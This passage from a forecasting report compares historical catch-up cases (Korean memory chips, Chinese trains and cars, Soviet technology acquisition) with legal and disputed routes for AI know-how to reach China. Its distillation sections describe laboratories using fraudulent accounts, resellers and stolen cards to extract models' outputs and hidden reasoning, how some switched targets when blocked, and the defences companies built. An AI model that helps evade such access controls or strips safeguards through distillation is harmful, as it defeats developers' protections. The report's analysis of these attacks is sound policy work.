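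The sources disagree about how far behind Samsung was in each generation. A popular web history, FAB's *From Tokyo to the memory crown*, has the fullest series. A 2009 blog post, *Reducing the Time Gap at Samsung Semiconductor*, covers three of the generations.

| DRAM generation | Samsung's first chips | Lag in FAB (years) | Lag in the blog post (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | late 1983 | 4 | – |
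| 256K | October 1984 | 3 | 2 |
| 1M | July 1986 | 2 | 1 |
| 4M | February 1988 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16M | 1990 | 0 | – |

Neither source is strong, but the first lag and the range at 4M have better support. The Computer History Museum dates the first 64K chip to 1979, which puts Samsung four to five years behind. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* also puts the lag at four years, down from ten before Samsung developed the chip. For the 4M chip, Kim cites Samsung material for a lag of six months, while ETRI, the state institute that coordinated a joint Korean project on that chip, gives a year. The two figures may refer to different events, since ETRI dates its success to February 1989, a year after Samsung's first 4M chips.

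Over the three generations from 64K to 4M, Samsung's lag fell from four years to between six months and one year, a drop of 3 to 3.5 years, or 1.0 to 1.2 years per generation. Samsung took 51 months to get through them, an average of 17 months each, while the leaders took 87 to 93 months, or about 30 months each. Samsung therefore advanced 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the leaders, and its lag shrank by eight to ten months each calendar year.

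The two series have different shapes, so extrapolating from them gives different results. FAB's lags fall in a straight line, by a year each time. If the lag before the blog's first figure was four years, it halves each time, from 4 years to 2, 1 and 0.5. A lag that halves every 17 months shrinks by about 4% a month. In the model in the first section, that happens when the follower's diffusion rate is 4% and its own research alone keeps pace with the leader. But a lag that keeps halving never reaches zero, so diffusion alone cannot explain how Samsung went on to overtake the leader.

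Samsung added money and a different way of organising development. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, describes how Japanese chipmakers kept falling behind in the 1970s. The Americans brought out the 4K chip when the Japanese had nearly matched the 1K, and the 16K when they had nearly matched the 4K. The Japanese broke this pattern by developing the 16K and 64K chips at the same time, and Samsung later did the same with the 4M and 16M. Between 1987 and 1992, Samsung's semiconductor division put about 40% of its revenue into capital spending, roughly double the industry average.

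Samsung was also lucky. The price of a 64K chip fell from about $3 to $0.30 within a year of mid-1984, and Kim puts Samsung's accumulated losses at about $250 million by the end of 1986, which the Samsung group's other businesses covered. Then a trade agreement between the United States and Japan led Japanese companies to cut production. Prices rose, and Samsung recovered five years of investment in about a year. Samsung had also bet on stacking memory cells above the chip's surface, while the two largest producers, Toshiba and NEC, dug trenches into it and later had to switch.

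Even the date of parity depends on what counts as parity. Shin reports that Toshiba had a sample of the 16M chip in 1989. If FAB is right that Samsung's first samples came in September 1990, Samsung was at least eight months behind on samples, and FAB's "parity" is generous. But Samsung was the first company to mass-produce the chip, in 1991, and was the largest maker of DRAMs by 1992. Korea did not pass Japan in memory chips until 1999. Samsung therefore took eight or nine years to reach parity, and Korea took 16.

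Most of the transfer was legal. Korean companies bought licences and imported their equipment (still 97% of it in 1989), and FAB describes Samsung recruiting Korean-American engineers from Intel and other American companies. Korean companies also took rivals' chips apart, and American companies later brought a series of patent suits. A forecaster should record some infringement alongside the licences, but there is no reliable figure for how much it contributed.

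### Chinese trains and cars

In 2004 China's Ministry of Railways invited foreign companies to bid to supply high-speed trains, on condition that they transfer the technology to Chinese factories. Bombardier, Kawasaki and Alstom won contracts that year, and Siemens followed in 2005. Of the 60 trains in Kawasaki's order, the company delivered three complete and six as kits, and a Chinese factory built the other 51. The trains entered service in April 2007. In August 2008 a line opened between Beijing and Tianjin with trains running at 350 km/h, faster than any other regular service on rails.

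Japan had been running trains at 210 km/h since 1964, so China closed a lag of about 40 years in four. The lag was long mainly because the leader was making little progress, as with language models in 2023. French trains were already running at 300 km/h around 1990, and the fastest European service in 2008 ran at 320 km/h. China had also been building its own prototypes, one of which reached 321 km/h in a 2002 test, so its engineers understood the technology they were licensing. China matched foreign speeds long before it could design trains independently. The Fuxing, a train built to Chinese standards, entered service in 2017, 13 years after the licences.

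Kawasaki later complained that its Chinese partner was presenting adapted Japanese technology as its own and seeking patents abroad. The partner replied that it had re-engineered the trains. In this report's terms, this is a dispute over what a private contract covered, and the original transfer was legal.

Car companies had much longer to learn. American Motors agreed a joint venture in China in 1983, and Volkswagen agreed one in 1984. Later rules capped the foreign share of such ventures at 50%, and this limit applied to passenger cars until 2022. The Chinese partners got models, production lines and experienced managers. But their profits came from building the foreign partner's cars, which gave them little reason to design an engine. In the 2010s, more than 25 years after the first ventures, several Chinese brands were still buying petrol engines from factories that Mitsubishi partly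 owned.

Some of the strongest Chinese carmakers, including Geely and BYD, developed outside the big joint ventures, and the industry caught up largely by switching to battery power. In 2023, China exported more cars than Japan for the first time. Here too there were accusations of copying. General Motors' Korean subsidiary sued the Chinese carmaker Chery over a small car in 2004, and they settled the next year.

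### The five cases side by side

| Case | Starting lag | What moved | Reviewed by the leader's government? | Follower's own research | Time to first local production | Time to parity | Frontier moving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet jet engines, 1946 | about 5 years | 55 engines, no drawings | yes, by export licence | strong airframe design, captured German engines | about 3 years | not by 1949 (lag up to 3 years) | yes |
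| Soviet mainframes, 1967 | about 7 years | machines, manuals, software, very few people | yes, with many leaks | large, poorly coordinated | about 4 years | never | yes |
| Korean memory chips, 1983 | about 4 years | licences, equipment, people | private contracts, nobody counted the hires | small at first, then very heavy | about 1.5 years | 8–9 years (Samsung), 16 (Korea) | yes, fast |
| Chinese fast trains, 2004 | about 40 years | trains, kits, designs, training | mostly commercial contracts | home-built prototypes | 2–3 years | 4 years (speed), 13 (own design) | barely |
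| Chinese cars, from 1983 | decades | models, production lines, managers | mostly commercial contracts | weak inside the joint ventures | about 1 year (assembly) | over 25 years (petrol engines) | slowly, then a switch to batteries |

Time to first local production is a poor guide to time to parity. The car ventures assembled vehicles almost at once but took decades to match foreign engines, while Soviet factories took three years to produce the Nene jet engine and had nearly halved the British lead by then. Mainframes and memory chips, the two cases with a steadily advancing frontier and the longest records, had similar starting lags but opposite outcomes. The clearest differences between them are that engineers moved freely in one case and hardly at all in the other, and that Korean companies had to compete with the leaders for sales to survive.

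### Adopting a technology and matching its makers

Five cases are a small sample. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, a 2010 paper by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, has a larger one, with data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

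That average measures how long countries take to start using a technology, rather than how long they take to match the leading producer. A country adopts the telephone when its people start using telephones, even if it imports every one of them. By this standard, France adopted advanced language models within days of their release, but that doesn't help predict when a French company will build the best one. Similarly, the Soviet Union had computers throughout the period in which it failed to match IBM's.

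I would give the 45-year average adoption lag almost no weight in forecasting AI parity. A country normally uses a technology before it matches the leaders in producing it, but the average is still not a minimum time to parity, because it includes many poor countries that nobody would expect to compete at the frontier and technologies that spread by steamship. The finding that adoption has sped up is more useful, since it is a reason not to apply time spans from the 1940s or the 1980s directly to AI.

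### Selection on success

People usually write histories of catching up about cases where somebody caught up. Shin's account of memory chips is a good example to use because it also covers parts of the chip industry where the leaders stayed ahead. The industry has three main segments, and only memory changed leaders. In microprocessors, the American companies Intel and AMD still led when Shin wrote in 2015. In application-specific chips, which are designed for a particular use, American design houses still led, though Taiwanese factories made the chips. Even in memory, the lead changed hands twice and then stayed in Korea for more than 20 years. Shin suggests that followers had their chance in memory because it needs the most capital and the least design work.

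Even the successful case of Korean chips includes failures. Hyundai began with a type of memory chip that was harder to make and could not produce enough working ones. It then switched to DRAM designs from a small American company, and fewer than 30% of its 256K chips worked. Goldstar, now LG, had an order for application-specific chips in 1984, but the American buyer cancelled it because the quality was too low. Samsung's was the most successful of several Korean attempts, so a history of Korean chips that covers only Samsung leaves out these failures.

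A rough count shows how much this matters. The count excludes jet engines because the parliamentary record covers only the first few years. If success means parity within ten years of the first transfer, two of the other four cases succeed, Samsung's chips and Chinese trains. Adding two failures from the chip industry, Goldstar's application-specific chips and a push by Japanese companies into that segment around 1990, lowers the rate to two out of six. If parity has to be national and the trains have to be Chinese designs, the rate falls to zero out of six. All these choices are defensible. One in three is a reasonable estimate for a follower with good legal access, but only as a starting point.

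The choice of cases can also make a forecaster too pessimistic. In the early 1980s the Korea Development Institute, a state research body, told its government in a confidential report that a country needed more than 100 million people, income above $10,000 a head, and enough domestic demand to absorb over half of its output to have a semiconductor industry. In East Asia only Japan qualified. The institute seems to have treated the features of a successful follower as requirements. Korea met none of them, but it had the world's largest DRAM maker within about a decade.

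### Which cases resemble AI

The Korean and Soviet patterns are the most useful to compare because the leader kept advancing in both, as it does in AI. Measuring the follower's speed relative to the leader's allows comparison across industries that advance at different rates. Samsung went through chip generations at 1.7 to 1.8 times the leaders' pace. A Chinese laboratory that did the same from seven months behind would catch up in nine or ten months. Instead, the Chinese lag in December 2026 is about as long as its average between 2023 and 2025. So far the record looks like that of the Soviet Ryad computers, whose lag was far longer but equally persistent.

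The causes are probably different. Soviet engineers had little contact with American ones, whereas Galeev and Sastry note that China has recruited specialists from leading foreign chip companies and top graduates from around the world. China resembles Korea in this respect, but its access to equipment is closer to the Soviet Union's, since Samsung could buy the best machines on the market and Chinese laboratories cannot legally buy the best AI chips. A forecaster might therefore start with a two-thirds probability that the lag stays roughly constant and a one-third probability that it shrinks as Korea's did, then adjust these as evidence comes in on research spending and computing power.

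The jet engines are a fair match for paid access to a closed model. The customer gets a working product without the drawings, much as the Soviets did, and has to infer the rest. Three years is probably far too long for AI, because training a model on another model's answers doesn't require reinventing an alloy. The analogy doesn't hold for open-weight models, which can be copied exactly in minutes. The case is still relevant because British companies were already moving on to another type of engine by the time the Soviets had their copy.

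Chinese trains would become the better guide if the leader stopped advancing, because of a pause or because progress ran out, since the follower would then have a fixed target to reach. The car industry would be relevant if a new method made the leader's experience less valuable, as batteries did with experience in petrol engines. Neither case is a good default while the frontier is advancing at its present pace.

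A rate from a past case already includes the effects of the channels that operated in it. Samsung's speed, for example, reflects whatever its recruits from Intel taught it, although nobody measured that. A forecaster who takes the Korean rate and then adds an allowance for hired engineers counts their contribution twice. It is safer to estimate each channel separately and use the historical rate to check the total.

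## Listing the legal channels for AI

A forecaster has to list the channels before estimating each one separately. Six channels cover most of what a follower can legally obtain in AI. The speeds in the table cover only the time until the follower obtains something, and learning to use it usually takes longer.

| Channel | What passes | How fast | Who records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | methods that someone has written down | the same day | nobody |
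| Open-weight models | a finished model to run or modify | hours | download sites, which don't see later copies |
| Paid access to closed models | answers, and sometimes the reasoning behind them | the same day, once a model is on sale | the company that sells access |
| Chips and rented computing | capacity to train and run models | months for chips, days for rentals | export officials for chips, data-centre owners for rentals |
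| People | tacit knowledge | months for a hire, years for a student | visa offices, which see people but not what they know |
| Joint laboratories and investment | tacit knowledge, contacts, money | years | investment regulators, in part |

### Papers and code

American export law exempts published information, so reading papers is lawful. A paper describes a method that worked, but it usually leaves out failed attempts and much of the engineering that made the method work at scale. In *Two Loops*, written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) points out that AI companies have strong incentives to guard their training know-how and the make-up of their data as trade secrets.

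The leader also learns from followers. DeepSeek's R1 popularised two techniques among open models: mixture-of-experts, in which a model activates only its relevant parts, and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it works through intermediate steps. R1 did not introduce mixture-of-experts, but Luong reports that both techniques are now standard in leading models. When the leader adopts a follower's method, the frontier advances too, so a forecaster who counts only what the follower learns will overstate how much open publication narrows the gap.

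### Open-weight models, now often Chinese

DeepSeek trained smaller versions of R1 from Llama 3, an open-weight model by the American company Meta, and from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Since then the main flow of open-weight models has reversed, and now runs from China to the United States. By March 2026 Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and were the largest family there. In a joint November report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. Companies chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. The investigators could not track much of this use, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

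China is now a second source for France or India to learn from. A state that can run a good open-weight model has a near-frontier model within hours, though it gains little ability to train one. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held that model back from general release five months earlier because it considered the model too dangerous.

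The United States has not broadly banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou describes a bill from 1 October that would bar federal agencies from using them, and a clause in the Senate's defence bill that would extend a Pentagon ban to models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. China may restrict the supply first. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A forecast for a third country should include some probability that legal access to these models becomes more restricted.

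### What a follower gains from paid access

A customer of a closed model can use it to help with research or can distil it, which means training another model on its outputs. The two uses affect a forecast differently. A laboratory whose engineers write code faster with a foreign model does research faster, and will keep some of that gain even when it has nothing left to copy. A laboratory that distils the model is closing the gap by diffusion. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Alibaba did both, using Claude to help build its internal training infrastructure and to generate training data.

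To use distillation, the follower still needs a pre-trained base model, either its own or an open-weight one. It collects the teacher model's answers to chosen tasks, discards the bad ones, and trains the base model, now the student, to reproduce the rest. This training is called supervised fine-tuning. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new tasks and a grader rewards good attempts. The teacher can also write these tasks or grade the attempts. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek had used Claude as a grader.

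The most valuable material is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because it contains steps that the answer omits. American companies now hide most of it and show customers a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a similar comparison that OpenAI ran on security tasks. Students given the exact reasoning again did better, even after some reinforcement learning.

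Anthropic's two scores correspond to odds of success of about 4.1 to 1 and 2.5 to 1, which differ by a factor of 1.6. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds, that equals about 87 points, or a fifth of the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. CAISI equated that gap with eight months, so seeing the full reasoning is worth about six weeks. This estimate is rough and rests on one benchmark, and the company that ran the test wants to show that hiding the reasoning works. The estimate also leaves out whatever a student model gains from the summaries.

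Distillation does not give a student the teacher's weights, or the training methods, failed experiments and data that produced them. A student also cannot learn from a model it cannot query, and Anthropic says it saw no attempts against its restricted Mythos models. The follower needs enough computing power to train on what it collects, and a student with too little capacity will not match its teacher however many answers it is trained on. But the gains spread beyond the tasks in the data, and the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or cyber operations even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

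### How much distillation the laboratories reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In its September report, Anthropic gave figures for five laboratories but no new count for MiniMax.

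| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, over periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

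The number of exchanges also does not measure how much a laboratory learned. The Shanghai team in the first section used 10,750 examples, and Anthropic found in its research that distillation can bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Alibaba therefore probably did not learn 44 times as much as Zhipu. Many of the exchanges also served purposes other than learning from Claude. Zhipu used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot, according to the same report, forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's.

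In September three American agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, issued an advisory on what they called industrial-scale distillation. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports their estimate of billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024. That looks low, since Anthropic's 190 million exchanges alone would contain 190 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens each. 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic from distillers. The three figures measure different things, and a forecaster should treat the volume as uncertain by at least a factor of ten. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' judgment that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which a token count can't establish.

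The attributions vary in strength. Anthropic says it traced its cases with high confidence from internet addresses and request data, sometimes with confirmation from other companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began in early July. OpenAI linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington has denied such accusations, saying that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously.

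Anthropic also has an interest in reporting high distillation figures. Seth (2026) reported in July, in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, that the company campaigns for tighter chip controls. High figures help that campaign because they suggest that Chinese laboratories kept up by copying and that the controls are working. Chip sellers have the opposite interest, since they gain if Washington concludes that controls don't slow China down. But Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought the problem trivial. Its figures are probably good evidence that the traffic was large, but weaker evidence of how much it mattered.

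### How companies and Washington responded

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that the company's new defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Anthropic had restricted access to its models' reasoning, trained classifiers to spot attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. In its own simulated attacks, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) adds that OpenAI was banning thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week.

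A company can count only the extraction it detects, and distillers can switch to other models. According to Anthropic, when Zhipu's researchers found Claude Fable too well defended, they switched to an older Claude model and to another American laboratory's best model. A 90% cut in extraction at one company could therefore mean a much smaller cut overall. Until there is independent evidence, a forecaster could assume that total extraction has fallen by between 10% and 90%.

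The US government has responded to distillation attacks mostly with warnings. Fudan University, in a critical account of American policy, dates the escalation to April, when the White House science office took up the issue. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise it with foreign governments. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another bill, which two House members introduced in October. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary guidance, but would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

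One of that bill's sponsors, Pat Harrigan, fears that China is deliberately staying six to 12 months behind, copying for 5% to 10% of the cost, and will surge ahead when American companies falter. He gives no source for the percentages. If China is following this plan, it risks the lockout described in the first section.

### Where distillation becomes unlawful

Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. Whether distillation is legal depends on who owns the teacher model and how the laboratory got access to it.

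| What the follower's laboratory does | Likely status in the US, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distils an open-weight model whose licence permits it | lawful |
| Pays for a closed model and uses it for ordinary work | lawful, where the company sells access |
| Pays in its own name and trains a rival model on the answers | breach of contract |
| Buys transcripts from a reseller | unclear, since the buyer may have no contract with the developer |
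| Gets round a regional ban with false identities | breach of contract, possibly fraud |
| Uses stolen payment cards or access keys | a crime, whatever happens to the answers |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so Chinese laboratories cannot buy access openly, as a French one could. Anthropic says they go through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. It alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company and that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. SenseTime's purchases are the hardest to classify, because whoever collected the transcripts may have broken a contract or a privacy law, but SenseTime may have broken neither.

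Even careful sources blur the distinction between breaking the law and breaching a contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's February accusation concerned a violation of corporate law, whereas Anthropic had complained of breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Mahmood, testifying to a House committee in April, described distillation as both stealing and a breach of the laboratories' terms. Just Security argues that Washington could already act under existing laws. Yet Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, asks for "a legislative clarification that distillation attacks are illegal", which the company would not need if the law were already clear. The companies' own position is also awkward because, as Johnson notes, media organisations and artists are suing American developers for training on their work without permission or payment.

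If Anthropic's allegations are right, most of the 190 million exchanges involved fraud and fall outside legal transfer. The forecaster still has to count them somewhere, because the follower's test scores reflect everything it learned, lawfully or not. Listing disputed transfers separately keeps them out of the legal total without attributing them to the follower's own research. Those transfers would move to the unlawful total if Congress passed one of the pending bills that create penalties.

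### Chips sold under licence

The US government changed its chip export rules repeatedly in 2025 and early 2026. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system with limits for many countries, and the Trump administration scrapped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. The Trump administration also began requiring a licence in April for the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia designed to meet earlier limits on sales to China. In July it agreed to allow H20 sales to China, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from them.

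In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power, with 25% of the proceeds going to the government. A Commerce Department rule put this into effect in January 2026, allowing case-by-case licences and capping shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

Deliveries were far below what the rules allowed. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025. In the quarter to October, after Washington had reopened the market, it sold about $50 million, partly because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying. The January rule would allow up to 500,000 H200s to go to China if American customers bought a million, but in late February 2026 Nvidia said it had still earned nothing from H200 sales there. For a forecast, the legal cap is an upper bound, and the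 seller's reported revenue is a better guide to actual deliveries.

The rules may tighten again. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) reports that in August two senators introduced four bills that would strengthen export controls and track China's AI capabilities, among other things.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. In its *2028* essay, Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May.

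Anthropic groups these rentals with smuggling as "illicit and evasive" access. Under this report's definition, they are a legal and potentially large form of transfer as long as the law stays as it was in May. The essay cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers therefore have good reason to look for computing power abroad, though a later section assesses how much the shortage limits them.

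Nobody publishes the volume of rentals. Export officials may know how many chips went to Malaysia, but only the data-centre owner knows who uses them. A forecaster can try estimating the computing power behind a company's models and subtracting what the company could have bought legally at home. The remainder will also include smuggled chips, so it could greatly overstate rentals. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

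### People who study, work and move

Hiring someone who has done the work is the most direct way to get tacit knowledge. Changing jobs or returning home after a degree abroad is normally lawful. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law restrict what the person may pass on, but not their use of the judgment and general skill they have acquired.

Public records only partly show how many AI researchers return to China. MacroPolo, a think tank, tracked authors at a leading AI conference and found that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. Some of that rise came from people who had trained in China and stayed there, so it doesn't measure returns alone. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025, so at most 13 had returned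 to China in about six years.

Those figures suggest that few people move, but a few can matter a great deal if they have run large training projects. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, so at most that share could have brought tacit knowledge home from the United States in person, and many of them had been there before the current methods existed.

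### Joint laboratories and investment

A foreign company's laboratory can train many local researchers who later work elsewhere. Microsoft opened one in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 four researchers there published residual networks, a design that made very deep neural networks practical. Researchers could legally work at the laboratory and then leave for a Chinese employer. No public register shows how much know-how such laboratories pass on.

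Investment mainly supplies money, which a follower can use to buy computing power, though investors may also bring contacts and advice. American rules in force since January 2025 forbid many investments in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations, and require investors to notify the Treasury above 10^23. Luong estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used 1.5 × 10^25, which is over the higher limit. But the rules exempt publicly traded shares, so an American fund may still buy shares in Alibaba. Notifications to the Treasury record some American investment, but not what the recipients learned from investors.

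### Putting bounds on what nobody records

The gains a forecaster attributes to each channel and to the follower's own research must add up to the follower's total progress. On Epoch's index, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, and since China's lag has stayed roughly constant, its best models have gained about the same, or 1.2 points a month. If the estimates for papers, distillation and hired engineers total 2 points a month, at least one is too high.

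For each channel, the forecaster then estimates how much passes. The lower bound is what somebody has seen. Two incomplete lists can show how much both have missed, using a method that biologists developed for counting animals. If the first list has *n*₁ entries, the second has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Anthropic has named seven Chinese laboratories that distilled its models. The September advisory lists six companies, five of which Anthropic also named (the sixth is StepFun). Together the lists name eight laboratories, and the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 7 × 6 / 5, or 8.4, which would mean almost none are missing. However, the formula assumes that the lists are independent, and they are not, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. This sharing inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate, so 8.4 is better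 treated as a lower bound. The same method would work for hired engineers, with professional profiles as one list and research paper bylines as the other.

A forecaster can set an upper bound from capacity, such as the number of staff who could have learned abroad or the number of chips the law allows. If only the detected volume is known, dividing it by the lowest believable detection rate also gives an upper bound. For example, if Anthropic caught at least a quarter of the distillation aimed at its models, the total was at most 760 million exchanges.

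The hardest step is converting volume into progress. For distillation, the six weeks calculated above are worth about 1.7 points on Epoch's scale. Suppose Chinese laboratories permanently lost access to the full reasoning, nothing else changed, and the gap therefore settled at 9.7 points instead of 8. In the first section's model, the steady gap is the difference between the leader's speed and the follower's own research rate, divided by the diffusion rate. A rise from 8 to 9.7 points means the diffusion rate fell by about 18%, so the full reasoning would account for roughly a fifth of everything China learns from the leader.

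That estimate could understate the whole effect of distillation, since it ignores what student models gain from summaries and final answers, or overstate it, since it rests on coding, which distillers target heavily. A strict lower bound would be zero. Distillation could also supply nearly all of the diffusion, which is roughly what the agencies' advisory implies. The evidence supports only a wide range, from a fifth to four-fifths, but the October defences should narrow it. If they hold across the industry and Chinese models still keep pace through mid-2027, the lower end will look more likely.

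### Counting the same knowledge once

The same method often reaches a country through several channels, so adding up the channels can count it more than once. An American laboratory's method may appear in a paper and then in a Chinese open-weight model, and an engineer who changes jobs may later take it to a new employer. Distillation figures have the same problem. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and resellers can sell one transcript to several buyers. In a forecast for France, an American idea that arrives in a Qwen model counts as one transfer, even though it has crossed two borders.

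Suppose a follower can learn the same trick, worth 0.3 points a month, from either a paper or an engineer it hires. Together, the two channels contribute 0.3. Adding up what each would supply alone gives 0.6, which counts the trick twice. Adding up what the follower would lose if only that channel closed gives zero, because it could still learn the trick from the other.

Other channels depend on each other, which causes the opposite error. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. If so, cutting off chips would also stop much of the distillation, and adding up the losses from closing each channel would count that loss twice. It is best to estimate the total diffusion rate directly from the follower's progress, and to use the separate ranges to estimate the effect of closing a particular channel.

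## Judging how long AI methods stay secret

How fast a follower learns depends partly on how long the leader's discoveries stay secret. Most of the evidence, from Soviet weapons design to recent language models, suggests that methods leak, but not at once, and that some kinds of knowledge leak much faster than others. The follower therefore doesn't usually have to rediscover everything, but the gap between the two states depends on more than computing power and skill.

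### What Soviet collectors obtained

*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (US Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) is the most detailed account of one state's effort to acquire another's technology. The Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) ran the main programme. Design bureaus in 12 industries told the VPK which Western documents and equipment they wanted, and it assigned the requests to collectors. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year. Collectors fully or partly met about a third of them, and the VPK kept the rest on its list.

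| Collector | Share of fully met requests | Share of the most significant acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet and East European intelligence services | 60–70% | about 90% |
| Science and academic bodies, collecting openly | about 20% | about 5% |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | about 15% | about 9% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because several collectors could get credit for the same item. The figures imply that a request met by the intelligence services was five or six times as likely to be among the most significant as one met by the science bodies.

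The table sorts acquisitions by who collected them, and intelligence officers often collected legally, so it doesn't show that legal transfer supplied only a tenth of what mattered. KGB and GRU (military intelligence) officers gathered material from open scientific conferences, and Soviet evaluators rated some of it among the most significant. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that reached Moscow each year were unclassified, and only 10% to 20% of those were under any other control, so 72% to 81% of all the documents were open to anyone.

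The legal share was smaller among the most valuable material. The Pentagon study estimated that about three-quarters of the most significant items had probably been under some Western control. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 review of the same data, put the controlled share of acquisitions at about 70%. That leaves a legal share of between 10% and 30% of the most valuable material, depending on whether legality is judged by who collected the material or by whether it was controlled. Both figures exclude anything Soviet engineers read without asking the VPK for it.

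Western material cut up to two years from Soviet research projects at an advanced stage and up to five from those at an early stage. Soviet designers estimated, for example, that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years in developing a radar. Yet the Soviets still took about as long as before to field a new weapon.

How the Soviets used the material explains much of this. Each year it raised the technical level of several thousand projects, while it shortened or removed research stages in more than a thousand. Soviet designers seem to have used much of the benefit to make weapons better rather than to field them sooner. Fielding times might also have grown without Western help as weapons became more complex, so unchanged times don't prove that the acquisitions had no effect on speed. Even so, a forecaster who subtracted the saved research time from the Soviet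 lag would have been badly wrong. The 1987 panel judged that the Soviet Union was still five to ten years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and was not closing the gap.

Legal purchases worked more slowly than espionage. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), they mainly strengthened the Soviet Union's general industrial base and helped its armed forces only later. The Soviets spent about seven years building the Kama truck plant with more than $1.5 billion of Western equipment and technology, and the plant began making military trucks in 1981.

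### Why the Pentagon might have overstated the threat

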